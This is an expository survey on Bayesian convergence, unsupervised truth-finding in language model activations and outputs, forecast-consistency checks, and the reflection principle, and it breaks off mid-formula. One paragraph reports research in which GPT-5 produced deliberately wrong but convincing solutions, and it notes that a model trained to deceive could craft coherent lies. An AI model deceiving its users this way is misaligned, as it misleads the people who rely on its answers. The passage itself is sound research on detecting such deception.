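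QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out a one-way version of the theorem. If Tom gives zero credence only to events that Mia also rules out, Mia can be certain that their forecasts will converge, even if Tom can't. If Mia's credences match the real chances, Tom's forecasts will almost certainly approach hers, provided that he hasn't ruled out anything that might really happen. This is the closest that these theorems come to guaranteeing truth, but Tom can't tell whether he meets that condition by inspecting his own credences.

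Even when all the conditions hold, it is the shared evidence that produces convergence, and each item of that evidence is a label for a simple statement, such as "the fourth toss was heads". Gaifman and Snir call their theorems "inner answers" because the reasoner's own starting credences define the worlds in which convergence might fail. They state that the theorems don't justify any particular starting point. Their framework assumes that reasoners are certain of every truth of arithmetic from the outset, so the theorems don't apply to someone who is unsure about a digit of pi.

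### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He accuses them of "orgulity", an old word for pride, because the theorems show that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at tasks where failure is, in one mathematical sense, the normal result.

A reasoner hears an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and judges whether it will ever turn into 0s for good. The reasoner gives half its credence to the digits being fair coin tosses forever. It gives the other half to strings that become permanent 0s after some number of fair tosses, possibly none. Within that half, the probability is 1/2 that the 0s begin at once, 1/4 that they begin after one toss, 1/8 after two, and so on.

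Suppose the string has 1s in places 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, where each place is two more than double the one before, and 0s everywhere else. This string never ends in permanent 0s, but the reasoner's credence that it will rises to about 0.57 by the end of each run of 0s, then drops at the next 1. After the 1 in place 22, for example, the credence is about one in four million, and the next 23 places, all 0s, bring it back above a half. Because this happens after every 1, the reasoner never stops changing its mind.

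Belot proves that strings like this exist for every open-minded reasoner, meaning one whose credence could always cross a half again, in either direction, given suitable further digits. These strings are also typical in a sense defined by a game. Two players build a string by taking turns to add as many digits as they like, and a set of strings is typical if the second player can steer the string into it whatever the first player does. Here the second player can do so by adding enough digits at each turn to push the reasoner's credence above a half and then below it again. Yet the reasoner gives zero credence to the set of strings on which it would fail.

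Belot finds it implausible that rational people should avoid being open-minded in this sense, and he gives another example that affects everyone. Suppose it snows on exactly the days when a forecaster puts the chance of snow below 0.5. The forecasts are too low by more than 0.5 on every snowy day and too high by at least 0.5 on every dry day. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters must be certain that their forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run, so every one of them gives zero credence to this pattern of weather.

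Cisewski and colleagues reply that Belot's notion of typicality is a bad guide to belief. In the same game, the second player can add enough heads to bring the proportion of heads above 99 percent, then enough tails to bring it below 1 percent, and keep repeating this with more extreme targets. In a typical sequence of coin tosses, the proportion of heads therefore swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Someone who always believed in what is typical would be immodest too, because they would be certain that a coin will behave this way.

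In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart respond that Belot doesn't endorse conditions this strong. That seems right. The objection requires only that a reasonable person may slightly doubt that they will succeed, since the theorems rule out any doubt. It doesn't require anyone to expect the strings that confuse them.

Adam Elga responded to this problem in 2016 by rejecting countable additivity, an assumption behind the convergence theorems. Under this assumption, if we can number infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities 1, 2, 3 and so on, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of the credences in each. De Finetti never accepted this as a requirement of coherence, so his followers are free to doubt that they will converge on the truth. They also can't use the convergence theorems to answer the charge of subjectivity unless they add an assumption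 that coherence doesn't require.

This freedom means that a coherent person may never learn anything about a question, however much evidence they collect. Cisewski and colleagues describe someone who is certain that a coin will behave like a fair one until some unknown day, and that from then on the proportion of heads will tend towards either 10 percent or 90 percent. This person gives zero credence to each particular day for the change, and so never believes that it has happened yet. They are modest enough, but no finite record of tosses shifts their credence of 1/2 in either outcome.

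Another response, from Huttegger (2015) in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, keeps countable additivity but considers very large finite numbers of observations instead of infinitely many. Huttegger argues that Belot's worries then largely disappear. A reasoner can consistently doubt whether its credence will be on the right side of one half after a million digits, and can assign that doubt a probability.

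This is a sensible answer to the charge of arrogance, but it weakens the reply about shared evidence, because starting credences still matter over a finite period. If Tom had begun with a credence of one in a million that the coin favours heads, he would have needed 20 more heads than tails to reach a half, which takes about 60 tosses on average. However many tosses we allow, a coherent person could have started with a credence in the truth so small, though above zero, that they would still be nearly certain it is false.

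## Searching for truth in language models by consistency

A coherent person can start from almost any credences, but a language model starts from what it learned from a vast amount of human writing. If most of that writing is accurate, answers that fit together according to the model may be much more likely to be true than coherence alone could guarantee. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways of using this to get true answers from models without labels, and some have worked surprisingly well. It is often hard to know how much consistency contributed, because the model's training and the researchers' choices also helped to single out the true answers.

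### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced the first well-known method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It searches for a sign of truth in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than in the model's answers.

The method turns each question into a pair of opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number from 0 to 1. If the probe gives p to the "Yes" statement and q to the "No" statement, training adjusts the weights to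 minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term encodes the coherence requirement that credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1. A probe could meet it by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term prevents this, because it is zero only if p or q is zero.

| p ("Yes") | q ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
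|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second term expresses an assumption that the model knows the answers. Burns and colleagues connect it with the rule that every statement is either true or false, but that rule is about truth values, and a coherent reasoner can give probability 0.5 to both a statement and its negation.

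They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, on topics from film reviews to common sense. The probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over five of the models; they left out the sixth because its training had included most of the question sets. Asking the models directly gave the right answer 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made each answer equally common. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the label-free method missed.

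The probe could also be right when the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on models, so the drop may have come more from the unfamiliar opening than from the falsehoods.

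The last two rows of the table show that exchanging p and q leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues scored the probe's answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle avoid this. Joining two statements with opposite truth values by "and" always produces a falsehood, which would show which end of the scale means false. This would rule out a complete reversal, as the die did earlier, but it would still allow other consistent worlds, such as one where everything a particular person believes is true.

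Consistency may not have contributed much to the method's success. Burns and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This technique has no term that makes credences sum to 1, yet it was right 70.1 percent of the time. Most of the accuracy apparently came from how the researchers built the pairs. Once they removed the effect of the last word, truth was likely to be the main difference left within each pair.

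### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question containing the letter "k", and do the reverse for every other question. Then p + q is always 1 and the smaller number is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

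Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any list of answers, and replace p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q wherever the probe's answer differs from the list. The new probe gives exactly the answers on the list, with the same loss as before. (They prove this for a corrected loss, because the original slightly favours low numbers. A probe that had to give every statement the same number would do best at 0.4.)

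This is the exchange argument applied one question at a time. It doesn't show that a real probe would learn such a pattern, because a weighted sum of activations can pick up only what the model represents. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added patterns that a model would represent. They took film reviews that the label-free methods could sort fairly accurately into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. Principal component analysis now mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. Many runs of contrast-consistent search did so perfectly and others didn't, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

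Real data is more likely to contain people's opinions than random bananas, so the next experiment added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever a text was about a company. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, but when the text was about a company, almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer she would have given. The other methods mostly still found the right topic.

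Probes trained with labels worked well in every experiment, so the activations still contained the right answers. The label-free methods had found whatever was most prominent. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe in the first Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

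*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, which removes other prominent features before training. This is a sensible way to handle distractions such as an irrelevant "banana" added to the prompts, but it is less clear how it could separate a model's knowledge from its predictions of what somebody else would believe.

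Farquhar and colleagues expect this second problem to affect future methods, even those with more demanding consistency rules. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet, and many of these sets of beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of them to list and compare. If so, a handful of labelled questions on which they disagree would be enough to choose between them, but the method would then depend on labels.

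### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues developed a much more successful method, internal coherence maximization. It works with written labels instead of activations. Given a few thousand unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, it searches for the set of true and false labels with the highest score. The score has two parts:

score = α × (predictability) − (number of contradictions).

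The researchers measure predictability by hiding one claim's label, showing the model all the other labelled claims, and recording the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every claim and add up the results. The total is high if all the labels reflect a single concept that the model recognises, such as correct arithmetic. Contradictions break simple rules, like the rule that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

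There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it whichever label is more probable under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, which helps it escape poor early choices, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy was only moderately lower.

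The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had found and compared the results with those from other kinds of training. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or an answer key | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (answer key) | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 (answer key) | 63.0 |
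| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 (human annotators) | 53.0 |

Asking the same models directly was often no better than guessing. Without labels, Wen and colleagues got results so close to those from real labels that they suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

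The rules against contradiction contributed fairly little to this success, most of which Wen and colleagues attribute to predictability. Removing the rules made results on the misconceptions only moderately worse. When the task was to choose the better reply, though, the search without the rules nearly always gave every claim the same label, which makes each label perfectly predictable. The rules mainly exclude this trivial solution.

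Predictability also helps with the problem of reversal. The labels are the ordinary words "true" and "false", and the model was trained on billions of sentences in which people used them. In an example from Wen and colleagues, two of the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Because of how people use the words, a model assigns a higher probability to calling both claims true than to calling both false, even though the opposite labels would be just as consistent.

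This dependence on the model's existing concepts can make errors in the labels hard to detect. Wen and colleagues found that labels from the search gave better results than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. They suspect that the search's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, some of the errors probably reflect the model's misunderstandings, and asking the same model to check its work is unlikely to reveal them.

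The method can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They always counted that poem as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than chance. Always preferring the sun is a perfectly consistent rule, but nothing in human writing suggests that this is what "better" means. The test was deliberately unfair, since no one could have guessed the rule, but a scientific discovery that contradicts most of what people have written might be just as hard for the method to find.

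Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety and lower on maths and coding. Human labels had a clear advantage in a separate test of the models that scored the assistants' replies. On two difficult question sets, most of these models did little better than chance, while the Sonnet scoring model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66 percent of the time.

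### What the model brings from its training

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in methods like this is already in the pretrained model. They use "coherence" in yet another sense, to mean the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a whole set of answers. To calculate that probability, we multiply together the probability of each answer given the answers before it.

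The best set of answers in this sense may differ from the best answers taken one at a time. In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30 for burgers and 0.30 for fries, mustard has 0.35 for burgers, and ketchup has 0.35 for fries. But people who like mayonnaise have it with both, so the probability of mayonnaise on both is 0.30, while the probability of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is only 0.175. Internal coherence maximization uses a similar measure, in which each answer depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

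Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy achieved by combining coherence with some labelled examples. The limit is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generated the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process. They add that this concerns the worst case, and that other methods might do better on typical problems.

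The theorem doesn't fully explain why coherent answers should be true, because it measures accuracy by agreement with the process that generated the data. If that process is people writing on the internet, and most of them repeat a misconception, the misconception counts as more accurate than the truth. To the objection that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory, Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the text a model learned from, so they start at a disadvantage. This seems right about theories that few people believe, but it doesn't cover mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

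One of their experiments suggests that comparing answers can reveal deception that judging them separately misses. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard maths problems and convincing solutions that were deliberately wrong. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to do the maths, tended to give the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when assessing them individually. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. This is some of the best evidence that consistency itself can help. The deception was artificial, though, and a model trained to deceive might produce lies that fit together better.

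In another experiment, a small model answered 100 maths problems, then repeatedly answered each one again, using its current answers to the others as examples. Its accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds, and it also improved on new problems. But accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9 percent. Picking the best of many noisy rounds accounts for some of this gap, but Qiu and colleagues also saw some early runs collapse. They suspect that these runs had settled on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. To prevent this, they drew half the new answers from the model's original behaviour. They also recommend stopping once accuracy begins to decline, but detecting that decline requires labels.

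### Harder tests

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose tasks in which truth was probably the most noticeable difference between the examples. Canavan and colleagues made this less likely in their tests of contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less computation. In the substitute, a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

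In one test, they paired right and wrong solutions to maths problems and gave one of the two, chosen at random, an added feature, such as extra exclamation marks, a different tense, or the approval of a character in the prompt. More noticeable features reduced accuracy more, and the character's approval reduced it the most.

Another test used public statements that fact-checkers had assessed, each of which also had a political leaning. The prompt told the model whether to judge a statement's truth or its political leaning. Most methods did well at identifying political leaning, but when the model was told to judge truth, most of them still sorted the statements by politics.

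Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of true examples. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of each answer, but someone looking for malicious code may have a collection in which 99 or 100 percent of the programs are safe. This imbalance could make contrast-consistent search fail, because if every "Yes" statement is true, subtracting the average of the "Yes" statements removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes". A balanced set of questions therefore gives the method some information about the answers, even though no individual question has a label.

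The researchers tried two remedies. They trained partly on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. They also tried finding several prominent patterns and combining them, hoping that one would be truth. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably.

### Requiring exactly one right answer

*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends contrast-consistent search to questions with more than two possible answers. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and a small neural network estimates from the model's activations whether each solution is right. The network learns from three conditions, without labels. First, its credences that a solution is right and that it is wrong should sum to 1 and be far apart. Second, solutions with the same final answer should get the same credence. Third, exactly one of the different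 final answers should be right.

The third condition makes the most difference. Without it, the network tended to call every solution right, which satisfies the other two conditions perfectly. The condition also rules out a complete reversal when there are at least three different answers, since a reversal would make at least two of them right. But it doesn't determine which answer is right.

It also assumes that at least one of the model's answers is correct. Wang and colleagues checked this on school maths problems, where ten attempts by one model included a correct answer about 91 percent of the time. On problems beyond the model's ability, the assumption would often be false, but the training would still push the network to endorse one of the answers.

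The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those maths problems for the verifier, the same network trained on labels, and a simple majority vote.

| Model | Majority vote | Verifier without labels | Verifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 53.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 89.5 | 91.4 | 92.1 |

Across three models and four sets of questions, the label-free verifier beat the majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The verifier adds up the credences of all the solutions that reach each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12 and get a credence of 0.5 each, while two give 15 and get 0.9 each. The totals are 2.5 and 1.8, so the verifier chooses 12. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the answer with the highest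 single credence, 15 in this example, the average accuracy was about the same as with a majority vote. Much of the verifier's success therefore depends on how often the model repeats an answer, and repetition helps only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Other researchers have tried to train consistency into the model itself. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the inconsistency this training is meant to reduce. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

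Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, penalise a model for giving credence to combinations that break a rule. Suppose the rule is that all flowers are mortal, and a model has a credence of 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and 0.2 that it is mortal. Treating the two as independent gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that the daffodil is a flower but not mortal, which breaks the rule. The model could reduce this to 0.18 by raising the second credence to 0.8, but it could reduce it further, to 0.08, by instead lowering the first to 0.1 and denying that daffodils are flowers.

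Calanzone and colleagues recognise that consistency training alone can make a model less accurate, so they add a set of known facts, such as that a daffodil is a flower. With these facts, the model broke far fewer rules about plants and animals it hadn't seen in training, and its accuracy improved considerably. The logical rules allowed new conclusions to be drawn from the known facts, but those facts were themselves labels.

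### Checking forecasts for consistency

Consistency checks are well suited to forecasts, because nobody knows the answers yet. Besides the chess positions described earlier, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4's predictions of future sports records. Some of the predicted records were worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible. They also found that a model acting as a judge sometimes denied a defendant bail but granted it when a felony was added to the defendant's criminal record.

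These checks show that something is wrong, but not how serious it is. Paleka and colleagues measure this by the largest profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, can guarantee whatever happens. The arbitrageur replaces the forecaster's credences with coherent ones and earns the resulting improvement in logarithmic score.

Suppose a forecaster has credence a in a statement and b in its negation, and the arbitrageur replaces them with r and 1 − r. The profit is

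2 log r − log a − log(1 − b) if the statement is true, and

2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − a) − log b if it is false.

The guaranteed profit is highest when these two amounts are equal. If a and b are both 0.6, then r is 0.5 and the profit is about 0.04, using natural logarithms. If both are 0.9, the profit is about 1.02. If they sum to 1, the profit is zero. The same deviation from 1 allows a larger profit near certainty. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a profit of 0.01, while 0.11 and 0.99, which also sum to 1.1, allow nearly 0.06.

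Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that did well on this measure usually had better Brier scores as well, but this needn't hold for every forecaster. A forecaster who gave 0.5 to every statement and 0.5 to its negation would pass this check perfectly, with a poor Brier score of 0.25. The models had presumably become both more accurate and more consistent as their general abilities improved. If developers trained models to pass the checks, the consistency scores might become a much worse guide to accuracy.

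This may also help explain why accuracy didn't improve when Paleka and colleagues repaired a forecaster's inconsistencies. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some repair of incoherent credences reduces their total error, but that repair can still make one of the credences less accurate, as with the earlier credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A. Anyone who scored only that credence would conclude that the repair had reduced accuracy.

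The guaranteed improvement is also tiny when credences are nearly coherent, however wrong they are. A forecaster with credences of 0.95 in rain and 0.06 in no rain has a total squared error of about 1.79 if it stays dry. Moving to the nearest coherent credences reduces this error by 0.00005.

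## Trusting one's later beliefs: reflection and the martingale condition

A change of belief can look wrong even when the beliefs before and after it are coherent. If a doctor says, "I think there's a 30 percent chance that this patient is infected, but by tomorrow I'll think it's 60 percent," we want to know why the doctor doesn't already think it's 60 percent. A rule against such statements would require more than coherence at a single time, but it would still need no labels.

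The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind in 1984, the reflection principle. It requires that

Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r

for every number r that your later credence might be. On the supposition that you will later have a credence of 0.6 in A, your credence in A should be 0.6 now. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating your future self as an expert.

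A simpler condition follows from it. By the laws of probability, your credence in A is an average of your credences in A given each possible later credence, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

Cr_now(A) = the sum, over every r, of Cr_now(Cr_later(A) = r) × Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r).

Reflection lets us replace the last factor with r. The right-hand side is then the expected value of your later credence, so your present credence must equal the credence you expect to have. Mathematicians call a sequence of numbers a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one, so this requirement is called the martingale condition. It allows large changes in your credence, as long as you don't expect them to raise or lower it on average.

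Planning to condition on new evidence satisfies both requirements. Suppose the doctor is waiting for a test result and has these credences.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Not infected | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

If the test is positive, which has probability 0.4, the doctor's credence in infection will rise to 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Otherwise it will fall to 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. The expected later credence is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as the present credence. The two are always equal, because multiplying each later credence by the probability of the test result cancels the division, which here leaves 0.24 + 0.06. Reflection also holds, because the doctor's later credence will be 0.6 in exactly the worlds where the test is positive.

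However, the doctor has to be certain of following the plan. Van Fraassen argued that conditioning by itself entails reflection. Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with showing that this argument confuses the opinions people might actually reach with those they think they might reach. Someone who will always condition, but doubts that they will, may have good reason to violate reflection.

The martingale condition is also weaker than reflection. A second doctor might expect the same two later credences with the same probabilities, but think the patient is certainly healthy if the credence rises to 0.6 and has an even chance of being infected if it falls to 0.1. This doctor's current credence is still 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the expected later credence, so the martingale condition holds. Reflection fails because the doctor expects the later credence to be misleading.

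### Bets before and after the evidence

David Lewis found a Dutch book argument for conditioning and wrote it up in 1972 as a course handout. He recalls in *Why conditionalize?* (online edition, 2010) that he thought the argument was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis.

Suppose the first doctor plans to overreact to a positive result by adopting a credence of 0.8 instead of 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this can arrange three bets:

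- Before the test, the doctor sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the patient is infected. If the test is negative, the bet is off and the doctor returns the 60 cents.
- Also before the test, the doctor pays 8 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the test is positive.
- If the test is positive, the doctor then buys a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the patient is infected.

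Each bet is fair by the doctor's credences at the time. The table shows the doctor's gains and losses in dollars.

| | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Second bet | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Third bet | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Total | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

After a positive result, the doctor buys back for 80 cents the bet they sold for 60. The second bet shifts part of this loss to the case where the test is negative, so the doctor loses either way. If the doctor planned to underreact, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

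This works only against someone whose rule for changing beliefs is fixed in advance, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out. A doctor who decides what to believe only after seeing the result might also arrive at 0.8, but the bookmaker wouldn't have known which side of the first two bets to take. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that even a doctor with a fixed rule could foresee the third bet and refuse the first. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply to them compelling.

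Van Fraassen used the same bets to defend reflection. We only need to replace "the test is positive" with "my later credence in the infection will be 0.8". Suppose you think this is 40 percent likely, and your credence in the infection, given that it happens, is 0.6. You will find all three bets fair when the bookmaker offers them, but you will lose 8 cents.

### Expecting to be drugged or to forget

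Despite this argument, most philosophers reject reflection as a general rule, because in some cases obeying it would be foolish. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you know that your credence that you can fly will soon be 0.99. To satisfy either reflection or the martingale condition, you would need to have that credence now.

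Forgetting causes the same problem. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect to forget this, though you will remember that you have spaghetti on 10 percent of nights. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but your credence now should be close to 1 because you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

Your credence can fall predictably even if you lose no memories. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the path, your credence that you are taking the mountain route is 1. You will arrive with accurate memories, but you would have the same memories if you had gone by sea, so your credence that you came by the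 mountains will fall to 0.5.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his mind. He defended a more general form of reflection that didn't rely on Dutch books.

Some supposed counterexamples are less convincing. Luc Bovens describes a small-town scientist who seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most such scientists rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs argues that the scientist should become less confident now instead of standing by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, provided that the scientist expects the new evidence to be true and not misleading. Suppose the scientist's credence is 0.9, with an 80 percent chance of falling to 0.01. Even if it would otherwise rise to 1, the expected later credence is only 0.8 × 0.01 +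 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, so I think Briggs is right that the scientist is already too confident.

### Repairing the principle

Briggs's first repair limits reflection to people who are certain that they will condition on whatever they learn and that what they learn will be true. People who expect to take LSQ or to forget what they had for dinner don't meet these conditions. For people who do meet them, reflection follows from the laws of probability if we also assume that they know their own credences and that they will learn exactly one of a list of possible pieces of evidence.

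Few people are certain that they will always respond correctly to evidence, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence your evidence will then support. In Maher's example, you are 90 percent sure that a persuasive magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. Whatever he says, he will convince you completely. If he says heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but your later credence will be 1. D is therefore 0.05, and your present credence in heads, supposing that he will convince you of it, should be 0.95. In the LSQ case, D is so large that learning about your future belief makes no difference to whether you now think you can fly.

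This formula is useful for calculating, but it doesn't exclude any coherent beliefs, even those of someone who expects to go mad. Briggs's proof shows that D is r minus your present credence in A conditional on your later credence being r, so the equation follows from coherence alone.

People can also obey reflection without trusting their own judgment. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who expects to overestimate the strength of his evidence as much as he underestimates it. These expected errors cancel, so D is zero. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence, since it results from Joe not knowing which way he will go wrong.

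### Where the betting argument fails

If it can be reasonable to violate reflection, there must be a flaw in van Fraassen's argument from the three bets. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the bets don't guarantee a loss, because the bookmaker might be wrong about your later credence. If your later credence is 0.8 but the bookmaker thinks it isn't, the bookmaker won't offer the third bet. You then make 72 cents from the first two bets if the patient isn't infected.

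Asking you wouldn't remove this risk, since people can be wrong about their own credences. In Rescorla's example, a defence lawyer who is nearly sure that a client is guilty may come to believe, mistakenly, that they think the client is innocent. Rescorla argues that once we allow for such mistakes, nobody can inflict a sure loss on a coherent person who updates by conditioning, even one who violates reflection. People who update by a different rule can still be made to suffer a sure loss.

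Briggs accepts that the bets form a Dutch book but denies that every Dutch book reveals incoherence. To tell which ones do, Briggs holds fixed the bets a person actually makes and asks whether they would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the person has different beliefs. Suppose your later credence turns out not to be 0.8, so you make only the first two bets and lose 8 cents. In a world where your credence did rise to 0.8 and the patient was healthy, the same two bets would have made 72 cents. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal only self-doubt, which is often sensible. For the bets against someone who doesn't condition, Briggs assumes, like Lewis, that nobody can be mistaken about their evidence. This excludes the worlds in which the evidence was different, so those bets do reveal incoherence.

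*Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that this test is too strict because it also counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent. Rescorla's answer seems stronger to me because it identifies a specific outcome in which the supposed victim makes money.

Whether people know their own credences matters a great deal. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. The expected value of her later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates the martingale condition.

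But if she isn't certain of heads, why doesn't she infer that the coin landed tails? She may know that her credence is 0.5 but have abandoned her earlier certainty that she would notice heads, in which case a bookmaker can exploit her. Or she may not know her own credence and so be unable to draw the inference. This second explanation is hard to defend if everyone knows that she bets according to her credences, because she could then learn her credence from her own prices. In two of the three betting arrangements that Zollman and Dorst consider, she must either correct herself or remain exploitable. They conclude that a violation can last only if the link between a person's beliefs and actions is somewhat unreliable, and they leave open whether such a person is irrational.

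### What logical inductors achieve

A logical inductor's credences can change without any new observation, because it keeps computing and receiving proofs. The argument from planned conditioning therefore doesn't apply to it. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate martingale condition, which they call "no expected net update", from the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the inductor.

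Take any sequence of sentences A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on that an efficient method can list, and choose a later day f(n) for each day n by a suitably simple rule. Write P_n for the credences on day n and E_n for the expected values those credences give. Then, as n grows, the gap between the two sides of

P_n(A_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(A_n))

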